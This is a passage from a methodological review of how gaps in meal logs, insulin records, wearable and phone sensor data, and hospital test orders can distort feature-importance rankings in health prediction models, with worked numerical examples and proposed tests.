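### What carbohydrate and insulin add to a forecast

Jeffries and colleagues trained five models, each with four sets of inputs, and tuned the settings of each version separately. They tested the models on people left out of the training data and on later data from some of the people included in it. The table gives the error for forecasts 30 minutes ahead, in mg/dL.

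| Model | Glucose only | With carbohydrate | With insulin | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GluForecast | 20.66 | 20.30 | 20.06 | 19.95 |
| LSTM | 20.59 | 20.46 | 20.16 | 20.06 |
| UniTS | 21.10 | 20.81 | 20.65 | 20.44 |
| LightGBM | 21.17 | 20.97 | 20.93 | 20.84 |
| Ridge regression | 22.16 | 22.05 | 22.14 | 22.03 |

GluForecast, LSTM and UniTS are neural networks that receive about 14 or 15 hours of history. LightGBM uses boosted trees, and ridge regression is a linear model that penalizes large coefficients. Both receive only two hours.

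Past glucose contributes most of the predictive accuracy in every model. Repeating the last reading as the forecast gives an error of 26.28. GluForecast cuts this by 5.62 using glucose alone, and by only another 0.71 when it also receives carbohydrate and insulin data. This small gain doesn't mean that food has a small effect on the body, because the glucose curve already reflects much of what the person has eaten and injected.

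Insulin helps more than carbohydrate in four of the five models, but how much more depends on the scoring method. In GluForecast, adding insulin to glucose alone lowers the error by 0.60 and adding carbohydrate lowers it by 0.36, a ratio of 1.7. Removing each from the full model raises the error by 0.35 and 0.11, a ratio of 3.2. Averaging the two results for each input, as a Shapley calculation does, gives 0.475 and 0.235, a ratio of 2.0. The ratios differ because the two records overlap: their separate gains add up to 0.96, but together they lower the error by only 0.71.

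In ridge regression the ranking is reversed, with carbohydrate lowering the error by 0.11 and insulin by 0.02. One likely reason is that a linear model has to give every insulin dose the same coefficient. A dose taken with dinner often precedes a rise in glucose, because the food acts too, while a dose taken to correct high glucose precedes a fall, so their effects partly cancel. This can't be the whole explanation, because insulin still adds only 0.02 when the model also receives the carbohydrate entries, which could distinguish the two kinds of dose. Unlogged meals may contribute, since a dose without a carbohydrate entry could be either a correction or a dose for a meal that wasn't logged.

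The ranking also changes with the measure of error. Jeffries and colleagues report the mean absolute relative difference, which is the average error as a percentage of the measured glucose. By this measure, carbohydrate helps UniTS slightly more than insulin does (10.99% against 11.05%). Adding carbohydrate to the glucose-only LSTM raises its error from 11.08% to 11.46%, and removing it from the full GluForecast model leaves the error at 10.76%. A percentage gives more weight to errors at low glucose, so an input that helps mainly with high values after meals can look useful by one measure but not by the other.

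### An untested explanation for insulin's lead

Jeffries and colleagues suggest that insulin records may improve forecasts more than meal records partly because the insulin data are better. Pumps report every five minutes, while people log food a few times a day at best. This explanation is plausible, and the calculation with a watch and a workout log showed how large such an effect can be. But they did not test it, and their other results don't show whether it is right.

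Some of those results support it. One analysis covered only forecasts made within about 30 minutes of a carbohydrate entry, averaging over all forecast lengths up to an hour. In these forecasts, carbohydrate was slightly more useful than insulin. The main weakness of the meal record is unlogged meals, and this group excludes them by definition. They fall into the comparison group, where they count as periods without food. However, carbohydrate entries would probably matter more just after a meal even if every meal had been logged. Insulin was much more useful in the half hour after a dose of more than two units with glucose above 250 mg/dL, when the patient or pump was correcting high glucose.

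The differences between models suggest that insulin's lead over carbohydrate depends on what each model can do with the records as well as on the quality of the records. All five models used the same insulin and carbohydrate records, yet insulin's lead ranged from 0.30 in the LSTM to 0.04 in LightGBM, and carbohydrate led by 0.09 in ridge regression. LightGBM and ridge regression also received the same two hours of history.

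A direct test would make the insulin record as poor as the meal log and repeat the ablation. The researchers would first reduce the pump's output to a few entries a day, for example by keeping only the larger doses. They would then replace some of these with unmarked zeros, shift others by the delay typical of typed entries, and add errors to the amounts. Retraining and retuning the models after each step would show whether frequency, missed entries, timing or amounts mattered most.

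If insulin's gain in GluForecast fell from 0.60 to about 0.36, which is carbohydrate's gain, data quality could account for insulin's whole lead. If it stayed near 0.60, the lead would need another explanation, such as the information that insulin records contain about unlogged meals. Nobody knows what share of meals the log misses, so the researchers would have to try several levels of damage to the insulin record and report the level at which the two inputs have equal gains. This test is more realistic than most deletion experiments because the deleted doses would still have affected the patient's glucose, just as unlogged meals do.

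The opposite test would improve the meal record. It would need participants whose meals researchers had supplied or observed. Comparing the complete list of meals with what the participants typed would measure the detection rate directly, but a study with supervised meals would be much smaller than MetaboNet.

### Exercise from watches, diaries and study videos

No device records exercise the way an insulin pump records doses, and studies differ in who or what records it. *GlucoseGo* (Russon, Allen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16,430 sessions from 834 people in four studies to predict, at the start of a workout, whether glucose would fall below 70 mg/dL before it ended. Participants in the two larger studies recorded their exercise on a watch, and those in the two smaller ones kept paper diaries. In all four studies, participants rated the intensity themselves.

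Russon and colleagues trained boosted trees with 406 inputs on data from the largest study, which followed adults in the Type 1 Diabetes Exercise Initiative (T1DEXI). Starting glucose, session length and the direction of glucose change ranked highest by SHAP value. The type and intensity of exercise contributed very little, which surprised the researchers because both have well-established effects on the body. When they built up a smaller model one input at a time, adding intensity slightly reduced its accuracy.

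They suggest that people may prepare for a hard session by eating or reducing their insulin, which would hide its effect, or that the ratings may be too noisy, because a session can mix easy and hard periods and people judge effort differently. In the T1DEXI data, glucose fell too low in 9.0% of light sessions, 8.6% of moderate ones and 9.6% of vigorous ones. Similar rates would be expected under either explanation. Measured heart rate from the same sessions could help distinguish them. If heart rate proved important where the self-rating did not, noise in the ratings would be the more likely cause.

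Duration ranks so high partly because of how Russon and colleagues counted lows. A session had a low if any reading during it was below the threshold, and longer sessions have more readings. If the risk were a constant 3% in every 15 minutes, it would be 5.9% over half an hour and 11.5% over an hour. The observed rates were 6.1% for sessions under 30 minutes, 11.9% for those of 30 to 60 minutes, and 16.6% for longer ones. Duration is a useful input for this forecast, but its rank is weak evidence that the body responds differently to the later part of a workout.

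Every session in the training data has an intensity rating, while about 5% of sessions in the other three studies have none. Unrecorded workouts are a larger gap. They have no rows in the data, so their absence can't lower any input's score, and their number is unknown. The researchers also excluded 2,744 recorded sessions because too many glucose readings were missing. Since the model compares recorded sessions only with one another, it can rank duration and intensity but can't measure how much it matters whether someone exercises.

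*Managing Exercise-Related Glycemic Events in Type 1 Diabetes* (Ma, Coopergard and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same T1DEXI adults, but only from workouts they did with a study video. The study assigned each person to aerobic, interval or resistance exercise, and participants reported the intensity. The models predicted low and high glucose during the workout and in the hour after it. Models that used only glucose readings did as well, within statistical uncertainty, as models that also used data on food, insulin, exercise and personal details.

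Sparse logging is a less convincing explanation here, because Ma and colleagues kept only people with at least 80 carbohydrate entries over the four weeks, or about three a day. They also required at least 200 insulin entries and 6,000 glucose readings, the latter being about three quarters of the possible number. They excluded people who inject insulin, which left 329 participants. The researchers dropped 120 of these participants' 2,021 workouts because they had too few glucose readings.

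Even so, the result doesn't show that exercise is unimportant. Every workout lasted about 30 minutes, so duration, which ranked second in GlucoseGo, hardly varied. Forecasts made at the end of a workout also used glucose readings taken during it, which already reflected its effect. And a minimum number of food entries ensures only that people used the log, since someone who eats six times a day and logs three would still qualify.

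*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (Tan and McBeth, 2026) uses recordings from 25 people with type 1 diabetes who wore a Fitbit for at least two weeks, so no one had to type in the activity data. The models always received glucose, carbohydrate and the insulin doses taken for meals or corrections. The fourth input was one of heart rate, steps, calories burned or basal insulin, the steady background dose.

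The overall results looked almost the same for all four inputs, but comparing the best model's errors person by person showed a small, consistent advantage for heart rate. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, heart rate gave more accurate results than steps or calories, with an effect size of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. For forecasts an hour ahead, the difference was significant only against steps.

How the data were recorded may explain some of that advantage. When the watch is off the wrist, heart rate is left blank, but steps are recorded as zero and calories at a background level, which look like real values. Tan and McBeth used data that had already been cleaned, and they don't report in their main text how much was missing beforehand. Their comparison therefore can't separate how useful heart rate is for forecasting from how well it was recorded.

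None of these three studies compared models using the same workouts both as participants logged them and as a watch detected them. Such a comparison would keep the exercise the same and change only the record. Researchers could use scheduled sessions to establish which workouts took place and calculate the share that each source missed. They would then train one model with the log, one with the watch data and one with both, and compare the variable rankings. Without such a comparison, a difference between two studies could come from the participants, the type of exercise or the recording method.

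### Models that allow for missing events

Some designs try to keep the model from treating missing data as evidence that nothing happened. For a watch, the simplest is a mask, a variable that marks whether data were missing in each five-minute row. Zero steps with a pulse reading mean the person was resting, while zero steps without one probably mean nobody was wearing the watch. The mask lets the model distinguish these cases.

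A mask can't help when the patient is wearing the watch but it fails to detect a bicycle ride. Masks are also much harder to build for meals, because a food log has no signal like the pulse, which shows that the watch is being worn. An app can record that the patient hasn't opened it since breakfast, but this doesn't show whether the patient has eaten since then.

Other designs change how a typed meal enters the model. In the five-minute grid, a 60-gram dinner is a single number surrounded by zeros, though the body absorbs it over hours. Huang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Intervention*, convert each entry into a curve that fades with time:

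effect at time t after the meal = κ × grams × e^(−t/τ)

Here κ sets the strength of the effect and τ sets how quickly it fades, and the model learns both for each person. If κ is 1 and τ is 60 minutes, the dinner has a value of 22 after one hour and 8 after two. The model therefore still has a signal from the meal in rows long after the one where the patient entered it.

The curve can also correct a consistent logging error. If a person always types 40 grams for a 60-gram meal, a κ 1.5 times as large gives the right effect. But if a meal has no entry, the curve stays at zero.

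#### Meal times inferred from glucose

In *SSM-CGM*, Isaac, Collin and Patel (2025) used glucose monitor and watch data from 741 adults without type 1 diabetes, some healthy and others with prediabetes or type 2 diabetes. The data included no meal log, so they trained a detector to recognise meals from the shape of the glucose curve, using another dataset in which 45 people had logged their meals. In validation, the detector found 80% of the logged meals, and 72% of its detections matched one. For every 100 logged meals, it would therefore flag about 80 correctly and add roughly 31 flags without a matching entry, some of which could be real meals that the participant forgot to log.

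The forecasting model weights its inputs at each step, and Isaac and colleagues average these weights to get importance scores. The meal flags ranked among the most important inputs, along with stress level, heart rate and breathing rate. This high ranking for meals looks like the result that is missing when meals are typed into a log.

However, the flags contain no information about meals beyond what is in the glucose readings. The detector examines six hours of glucose readings at a time, including some taken after the moment it is classifying, so a flag at noon can depend on glucose at one o'clock. The forecasting model also receives flags for the hour it has to forecast. Isaac and colleagues treat these flags as a substitute for planned meals, but the flags seem to come from the same detector, which would need the readings that the model is supposed to predict. If so, the high score is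 partly due to information about future glucose. A fairer test would use flags calculated only from earlier readings, or mealtimes that people planned and reported in advance.

The flags also don't show the size of the meal, and the data have no record of insulin. Forecast errors were larger for people who take insulin, and Isaac and colleagues suspect that the missing insulin records are the reason.

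#### Using the meal log only when it helps

The models described so far apply the same learned function to every forecast. *GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes the small gains in MetaboNet-Bench as a sign that such models use the extra data poorly, because how useful a meal log is changes from hour to hour. In the paper's system, a language model writes and runs new analysis code for each forecast, using one person's glucose, watch data, meal log and health profile.

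The test included nine people, three each with normal glucose, prediabetes and diabetes, but none with type 1. For a typical forecast, five and a half days of history and 22 logged meals were available. In a sample of 576 forecasts, the code read the meal log in 90% of those made after a meal and 48% of those made in quiet periods. In one forecast made three minutes after a meal entry, the code searched the person's record for lunches and dinners with more than 50 grams of carbohydrate and based its estimate on how the person's glucose had responded to them.

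After meals, the additional data reduced the system's error at 60 minutes from 31.0 to 26.5 mg/dL. Chronos-2, a general forecasting model that received the same kinds of data, improved only from 31.9 to 31.1 mg/dL. This supports the view that a typed log can contain much more useful information than a conventional model extracts. However, Sun and colleagues added the meal log, heart rate, activity and health profile together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the meal log.

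The 90% and 48% figures are also a poor substitute for an importance score, because code can read the log and barely change the forecast. A period counts as quiet when the records show no recent meal or exercise, so the period after a lunch that someone forgot to log would also count as quiet, and reading the log more often would not recover the missing meal.

Even with the same records, how much the extra data appeared to help depended on the language model. The extra data reduced the average error across forecasts from 30 minutes to two hours ahead by 1.4 mg/dL with Claude Opus 5 and by 0.3 mg/dL with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

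## Phone and wearable studies of behaviour, mood and recovery

Misleading importance rankings are hard to spot in studies of smoking, drinking, mood and recovery from surgery. Nobody knows in advance, for example, how useful a phone's light sensor should be for predicting a teenager's mental health. Carbohydrate and insulin, by contrast, have known effects on glucose, so a surprising rank for either stands out. Readers of the phone and wearable studies therefore need to know how the gaps in the data arose and how the researchers handled them before they can judge the rankings.

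### How the gaps arise

Some gaps in wearable data occur because people take a watch off to charge it, swim or sleep, but many have less obvious causes. Braem, Yavuz and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Data Statistics Provide Causal Insights into Data Loss*, analysed two weeks of data from 77 people with type 2 diabetes who wore a glucose sensor and a Fitbit. Even after they dropped recordings missing more than half their data, the typical recording lacked 11% of its readings for glucose, 9% for heart rate and 15% for step count.

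The glucose sensor could store only eight hours of readings, after which it overwrote the oldest ones. Somebody who scanned it at 10 p.m. and again at 8 a.m. would lose the readings from 10 p.m. to midnight, and the missing readings clustered between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. The researchers planned to transfer the Fitbit data after a week, but the device's memory filled up after about six days, and every participant lost step counts on days 6 and 7. Everyone had started on a Thursday, so these losses fell on the same weekdays. A model trained on such data could mistake the effect of a full memory for an effect of the day of the week.

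The heart rate data had 5,682 gaps, and far more of them lasted a single minute than would be expected if the data were lost at random. Braem and colleagues suspect that the sensor briefly lost contact with the skin. They describe the missing step counts as "missing not at random" in one passage and "missing at random" in another, so the physical causes are a better guide than the labels.

The Fitbit stores a zero when it has no reading, so researchers must decide which zeros are missing data. Braem and colleagues treated a heart rate of zero as missing. They treated zero steps as missing if heart rate was also zero, or if the zeros lasted for two hours between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. The two-hour rule also marks real inactivity as missing, such as sitting through a long film. They then dropped days with too little heart-rate data and days with 1,000 steps or fewer, which could exclude a day spent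 in bed with flu. Rules like these avoid counting time when the device wasn't worn as rest, but they can also remove the least active days, which may be the most informative ones for a model of illness or low mood.

Phone studies also lose data when owners switch sensors off or stop answering questions. Kadirvelu, Bellido Bel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health*, asked 103 pupils at three London schools to use an app for two weeks. Of these, 36 enabled no sensors. By day 14, only 14 pupils were still answering the daily questions, while 36 phones were still supplying sensor data. The app could record ambient light, background noise and app use only on Android phones, and 78 of the pupils had iPhones.

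Whether patients complete a questionnaire can depend more on the clinic than on the patients. Barbalat, Plasse and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating incomplete patient-reported outcomes in schizophrenia*, studied 2,363 people in a French network of rehabilitation centres, where each of six questionnaires was missing between 32% and 44% of its results. Their model for predicting which results would be missing scored between 0.73 and 0.78, where guessing scores 0.5. The treatment centre was by far the most important input, and a model given only the centre scored between 0.71 and 0.77.

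Results were missing more often for homeless people and those without a high-school diploma, and less often for people with four or more suicide attempts, perhaps because clinics follow them more closely. One questionnaire asks whether patients take their medication as prescribed. Staff don't give it to patients who take no antipsychotics, so a blank can mean that the questions don't apply.

These figures come from clinic questionnaires and may not carry over to prompts on a phone, but they do show how a "was missing" variable could pick up which centre treated the patient. If one centre collects few questionnaires and also treats sicker patients, a missing questionnaire will predict a poor outcome because missing questionnaires are more common at that centre. The variable could then rank high in this network but be useless at a clinic outside it.

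### What four studies ranked highest

Besides the study of London pupils, three other studies relate what people report to what their devices record. Perski, Kale and colleagues (2024) followed people who had just quit smoking (*Supervised machine learning to predict smoking lapses from Ecological Momentary Assessments*). Kwak, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict heavy drinking a week ahead among South Koreans in their twenties (*Week-Ahead Prediction of High-Risk Drinking Episodes Among Young Adults Using Wearable Biosignals*). Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used Apple Watch and iPhone data to predict how people with depression said they felt at that moment (*Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*).

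| Topic | People analysed | Treatment of blanks | Highest-ranked inputs | Score for new people (guessing = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lapses | 38, of whom 30 had enough sensor data | Filled from the person's other values | Confidence and motivation to stay off cigarettes | 0.64 without sensors, 0.75 with them |
| Heavy drinking | 206, over 620 weeks | Sparse weeks dropped, other blanks filled or left | Calories burned, impulsivity | 0.65 to 0.68 |
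| Teenage mental health | 67 with both answers and sensor data | Set to −1 if a sensor was unavailable | Negative thinking, location, app use | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Momentary mood | 245 | Sessions without heart rate dropped, other blanks filled with the median | Resting energy use, surrounding noise, heart rate variability | 0.51 to 0.59 |

The third row gives the ranking for general emotional and behavioural difficulties, one of four outcomes in that study. The models in the last row are only slightly better than guessing, so a high SHAP rank is weak evidence that an input is closely related to mood.

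### Missing answers and missing heartbeats

Perski and colleagues prompted participants 16 times a day for ten days, while a Fitbit recorded heart rate and steps. Confidence and motivation were the two most important inputs both with and without the sensor data. Psychologists would expect this, but the answers to the prompts may also have had better coverage than the sensor readings. The 38 participants answered 77% of the prompts on average. The minimum for sensor data was 20% coverage on five of the ten days, so a person could be included with readings for only a tenth of the study.

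The researchers filled in missing values with a Kalman filter, which estimates each one from the other values in the same series. This suits measures that change slowly, as confidence often does. It can't recover a jump in heart rate shortly before a cigarette if the person wasn't wearing the watch.

Filling in missing answers may also have affected the record of lapses. The paper reports 6,080 responses to prompts, which is exactly the number of prompts that 38 people would receive (38 × 16 × 10). Participants answered only 77% of prompts, so about 1,400 of these responses must have been filled in. If these included answers to the question about smoking, most unreported lapses were probably filled in as "no", because only 6.9% of all entries recorded a lapse.

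Adding the sensors appeared to improve the score from 0.90 to 0.95 when the researchers tested the model on new moments from the same people. But the 0.90 comes from 38 people and the 0.95 from the 30 with enough sensor data, so leaving out eight people may explain some of the improvement.

Age was also among the five most important inputs, which is odd for a model that predicts the next hour. The share of entries with a lapse ranged from 0% to 74% between participants, and with so few people, age can help a model identify those who lapse often. This would help only with people in the training data, and the scores fell sharply for anyone else, as the table shows.

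A ranking for the whole group can also hide differences between people. Perski and colleagues trained separate models for 11 participants, and the trend in heart rate was among the ten most important inputs for about half of them. They warn against relying too heavily on importance scores and recommend checking the scores with other methods and in other groups.

### Inputs that reveal sex or the type of phone

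In the drinking study, calories burned was the most important input in a boosted-tree model, with a score of 0.92 against 0.54 for impulsivity. In a random forest, impulsivity ranked first with 0.045, but four of the next five inputs were measures of calories. The scores of those four measures add up to 0.14, about three times the score of impulsivity, although their true joint score would be lower if their effects partly cancelled.

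Lower calorie use tended to raise the predicted risk in the boosted trees. Kwak and colleagues point out that a watch's calorie figures depend partly on the type of activity, the device's estimation method and how long the person wears it, so they don't interpret the result as a sign of altered metabolism.

The definition of heavy drinking suggests another explanation. It used a score on an alcohol questionnaire, with a cut-off of 20 for men and 10 for women, so a woman who scored 12 counted as a high-risk drinker but a man with the same score did not. Sex isn't among the listed inputs, but women burn fewer calories on average, so the calorie figures could indicate which cut-off applied. The week's lowest calorie figure per minute ranked fourth in the random forest, which fits this explanation. That figure is close to a person's resting rate, which depends on sex and body size and has little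 to do with what the person did that week.

Adding sex as an input and recomputing the scores would test this. If calories then fell down the ranking, their importance came mostly from distinguishing men from women. Wear time is harder to rule out because a Fitbit records background calories even when it is off the wrist. Kwak and colleagues dropped weeks with too few observations, but they describe how they handled the remaining missing values only as "simple imputation or model-tolerant missingness strategies", so readers can't tell how much of the calorie data was recorded while the device was being worn.

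Akre-Bhide and colleagues also suggest that their mood models may have learned the participants' sex from resting energy use, which, to their surprise, ranked near the top in most of the models. Apple has not published its method for calculating resting energy use, but the standard formula uses age, sex, weight and height, and the values in the study differed clearly between men and women.

The models also received the number of readings the watch took before each set of questions. These counts act like a graded "was missing" variable. They may also reflect what the person was doing, because the watch doesn't take readings at a fixed rate. Some of the importance of heart rate variability could therefore come from how often the watch measured it.

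The researchers first left out participants with too few answers or too little watch data, then dropped sessions without any heart-rate reading, about 7% of the total. Both steps make the remaining data more reliable, but they also mean the rankings don't cover people who rarely wear the watch, some of whom may be the most depressed.

In the study of London pupils, 54 of the 92 sensor inputs exist only on Android and 8 only on iPhones. Kadirvelu and colleagues entered −1 wherever a sensor was unavailable, so that the model could learn from which readings were missing. But a neural network treats inputs as quantities, and −1 is close to zero. A phone with its step counter switched off therefore looks almost the same as one whose owner didn't move, and an iPhone, which supplies no light readings, looks like a phone in a dark room.

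One of their main findings was that pupils at high risk of emotional and behavioural difficulties had higher ambient light readings, which the researchers link to light at night and disturbed sleep. If the comparison included the −1 values, the difference could also arise because more of the high-risk pupils had Android phones. Repeating the comparison among Android users alone would remove this problem, but there were only 25 of them.

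Location may also be a stand-in for a pupil's school or neighbourhood. The pupils came from three schools in areas with different levels of deprivation, and their average latitude had a correlation of 0.38 with their difficulties score. The ranking also pools the inputs from each sensor but lists every question separately. App use combines 36 inputs, while negative thinking is a single answer, so their positions aren't directly comparable.

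### Why an insignificant difference doesn't clear the gaps

Researchers often reassure readers by showing that a model works equally well for people with more and less complete data. Kadirvelu and colleagues compared pupils who had enabled at most three sensors with those who had enabled more. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of high-risk and low-risk pupils that the model classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy for suicidal thoughts was 0.74 with fewer sensors and 0.72 with more, but for eating-disorder risk it was 0.80 with fewer and only 0.56 with more.

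They conclude that there is no evidence of bias against pupils with fewer sensors, and suggest that the extra sensors may add noise to the predictions of eating disorders. But the comparison involves only 67 pupils, about a third of whom were at high risk for either outcome. If the two groups were similar in size and make-up, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about ±0.23. The small difference for suicidal thoughts is therefore compatible with a large advantage for either group, and the large difference for eating disorders could be mostly chance.

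In *Predicting Outcomes in Patients Undergoing Pancreatectomy Using Wearable Technology and Machine Learning*, Cos, Li and colleagues (2021) gave 48 patients a Fitbit to wear before pancreatic surgery and used a model to predict who would recover without serious complications or readmission. Patients whom the model classified correctly had an average of 17 days with at least half of the expected heart-rate readings, while those it classified incorrectly had 25. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.12), and the researchers write that this suggests missing data did not affect the model's performance.

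A P value of 0.12 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 12% of the time if the two groups were alike, not that they are alike. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the model classified about 29 patients correctly and 19 incorrectly. With the reported standard deviations of 10 and 25 days, the data are compatible with anything from about 5 fewer well-covered days in the misclassified group to about 20 more. The true difference would have to be about 15 days or more for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result, and the average patient had only 19 well-covered days.

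Even with a larger sample, the number of well-covered days would be a poor measure of missing data. Patients wore the watch for between 6 and 153 days, depending largely on how long they waited for surgery. Someone with 40 well-covered days out of 80 has more of them than someone with 14 out of 14, but a far less complete record. The share of the waiting period with good data would be a better measure. It still would not capture any harm that gaps did to the model's training, which could worsen predictions for every patient, including those with complete records.

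The test also covers only accuracy, but the paper goes on to interpret the ranking of the inputs. The input with the highest SHAP score describes how much the smoothness of the heart-rate trace varied from day to day. The researchers filled many of the gaps with estimates based on readings from the surrounding minutes, which probably makes a trace smoother. A patient who wore the watch all day on some days and half the day on others could therefore get a high value without any change in the heart. The researchers could check for this by deleting readings in realistic patterns from the patients with the most complete data, filling the gaps in the same way, and seeing whether this input still ranks first.

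### The same activity from a questionnaire and an accelerometer

Most of these studies compare self-reports of feelings with sensor readings of movement. If one ranks as more important, it may have been measured better, or it may matter more. Cohort studies come closer to isolating measurement quality when they measure the same thing, physical activity, with both a questionnaire and an accelerometer (a motion sensor worn for some days), and then record who dies.

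The formulas for noisy inputs predict the result of such a comparison. Suppose that differences in true activity account for 25% of the variance in the questionnaire answers and 81% of the variance in the accelerometer readings, and that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. In separate models, activity would appear 1.8 times as important when measured by accelerometer as when measured by questionnaire (the ratio of the square roots, 0.9 and 0.5). In a linear model with both inputs, the accelerometer would get about seven times the weight of the questionnaire, although both measure the same activity.

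In a real cohort, the two instruments would differ in more than measurement quality. Questionnaires usually ask about sport and walking in a normal week, while an accelerometer also picks up housework and pacing about. People who are already seriously ill move less, so a low reading can be an early sign of the disease that later kills them, even if their usual exercise had nothing to do with it. A fair comparison would use the same people for both instruments, adjust for the same other inputs, and leave out deaths in the first years. If the accelerometer still predicted death more strongly, the difference would be a rough upper limit on how much predictive strength the questionnaire's poor quality had hidden.

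### A sensor model that relies less on age and sex

If calories or resting energy use can reveal a person's sex, a model with far more sensor data might reveal much more. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, SensorFM, which Google researchers and university colleagues trained on recordings from five million people. It is trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a recording. SensorFM turns each recording into a list of numbers, which the researchers use in simple linear models to predict 35 outcomes, including heart disease, sleep disorders and depression.

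Narayanswamy and colleagues trained four sizes of the model, from 100,000 to 100 million adjustable values, and gave the larger ones more data. Adding demographic inputs such as age and sex improved predictions less for the largest model than for the smaller ones on 33 of the 35 outcomes. Demographic inputs were also less important in the models built on the largest version. They suggest that the model may have learned these traits implicitly from the sensor data.

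Recorded age and sex can add little to a model that already infers them from sensor data, even though they still matter for health and the predictions still depend on them. Suppose that a disease depends only on age, and that a model estimates age from heart rate and movement. If its estimate has a correlation of 0.5 with true age, the sensors explain 25% of the variation in the disease, and recorded age adds the other 75 percentage points. If the correlation is 0.9, the sensors explain 81% and recorded age adds 19 points, about a quarter as much, although age has the same effect on the disease in both cases.

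Some of the results fit this explanation. Several of the outcomes are heart disease risk scores, which doctors calculate partly from age and sex, so a sensor model that predicts them well has probably picked up information about both. Adding recorded demographics still improved the largest model on 22 of the 30 outcomes where the researchers tested this, and on 6 of the 30 it did no better than a model that used demographics alone.

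Because the researchers increased the amount of data and the size of the model together, the comparison can't show which of the two reduced the reliance on demographics. SensorFM also accepts recordings with their gaps left in, so its list of numbers may reflect when people wear the watch as well as what their bodies do. Researchers could test whether the list predicts age, sex and wear time, then remove whatever predicts each of these and measure how much accuracy the health predictions lose.

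## Cohorts and hospital records in which being measured predicts the outcome

Gaps in a hospital's laboratory data depend largely on what its doctors suspect, whereas gaps in watch data depend on when people wear the watch. A doctor's decision to order a test reflects their judgement of the risk before anyone knows the result. A model trained on the records can learn from that judgement, but the information it gains from the order may be counted in the importance score for the test result.

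### How a test result gets credit for the order

Suppose doctors measure lactate in the 200 of 1,000 patients who worry them most. Of these 200, 40 die in hospital, compared with 16 of the other 800, so the overall risk is 5.6%. Suppose also that the lactate result doesn't help predict death, because the risk among tested patients is 20% whether their lactate is high or normal.

A decision tree with one question has two branches, and the training program must send the blanks down one of them. A cut-off between two recorded results would put some tested patients in the same branch as the untested ones. The program gets better predictions by setting the cut-off below the lowest recorded result, as in "is lactate above 0.1?", and sending the blanks down the "no" branch. All 200 tested patients then get a predicted risk of 20%, and all 800 untested patients get 2%. The prediction therefore depends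 only on whether a doctor ordered the test, even though the tree's question is about the lactate level.

Lactate is the model's only input, so its SHAP value is the whole difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk. This value is +14.4 points for a tested patient and −3.6 for an untested one, which gives an importance score of 5.76.

Suppose instead that the result is informative, with a risk of 30% for the 100 patients with high lactate and 10% for the 100 with normal lactate. A tree with a second split predicts all three risks correctly. The SHAP values, in percentage points, are +24.4 for a high result, +4.4 for a normal one and −3.6 for a blank, and their average size is again 5.76. Lactate therefore gets the same score whether a high result triples the estimated risk compared with a normal one or the result makes no difference. The explanation for a patient with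 a normal result also shows lactate raising their risk, because a doctor was worried enough to order the test.

The order and the result can be separated by filling the blanks with random draws from the recorded results and adding a "was tested" variable:

| What the model receives | Score of an informative result | Score of a worthless result | Score of "was tested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks left in | 5.76 | 5.76 | none |
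| Random draws and "was tested" | 2.0 | 0 | 5.76 |
| Random draws only | 2.0 | 0 | none |

In the second row, a tested patient with a normal result gets +10.4 points for being tested and −6 for the result, which is much closer to how a doctor would explain it. In the third row, the model can't see whether the test was ordered. The worthless test then scores zero, as it should, but the model also loses the information in doctors' decisions about whom to test.

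Nohara and colleagues use a different score, the average of the squared SHAP values. With blanks left in, this score would be 72 for the informative test and 52 for the worthless one, so it would differ between the two but still be high for the worthless test.

Nohara and colleagues' study of 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital suggests a way to see how a model treats missing values. They plot the SHAP values of all patients and colour those with a missing value black. Staff assessed the level of paralysis in every stroke patient, so the few blanks arose mostly by chance, and the black dots lie in the middle of the plot. They also give blood glucose as an illustration, without reporting SHAP values for it. Staff measured glucose mainly in patients with diabetes, so most of the blanks belong to people with low glucose, and Nohara and colleagues expect that the black dots may lie to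 one side. Black dots far from zero show that the model uses the blank, but not that the blank is informative, since XGBoost also gave large SHAP values to some blanks that researchers had created at random.

### When the timing of a test predicts better than its result

In the classic study of how much information a test order carries, *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) analysed the records of 669,452 patients seen within one year at two large Boston hospitals and checked who was still alive three years later. For 233 of the 272 common laboratory tests they studied (86%), merely having had the test was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race.

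For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die than those who didn't. For the other 22, they were less likely to die. These 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. Whether a missing result predicts a higher or lower risk of death therefore depends on the test.

The white blood cell count shows how strong the effect can be. On average, 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived three years, compared with 86.7% after a low count and 87.9% after a high one. But only 85.4% survived if the normal count came from a test at 4 a.m., while 93.0% survived after a low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% after a high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Survival differed even more with the time since the previous test. It was 78.9% when a normal count came less than a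 day after the previous test, but above 95% when an abnormal count came after a gap of a year or more.

Agniel and colleagues then compared how well test results and test timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the same test was last done. For 174 tests, the results or timing, or both, improved on a model with only age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of those 174 tests (68%).

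Much of this lead depends on repeat testing. When the models used only one test per patient, which removed the time between tests as a predictor, the best single predictor was the result or its "abnormal" flag for 126 tests and the hour or weekday for 118. Each model was also deliberately simple, covering a single type of test and leaving out diagnoses, medicines and smoking, so the 68% doesn't show how much timing would add to a full hospital model. Some substances in the blood vary over the day, so part of the effect of the hour may be biological.

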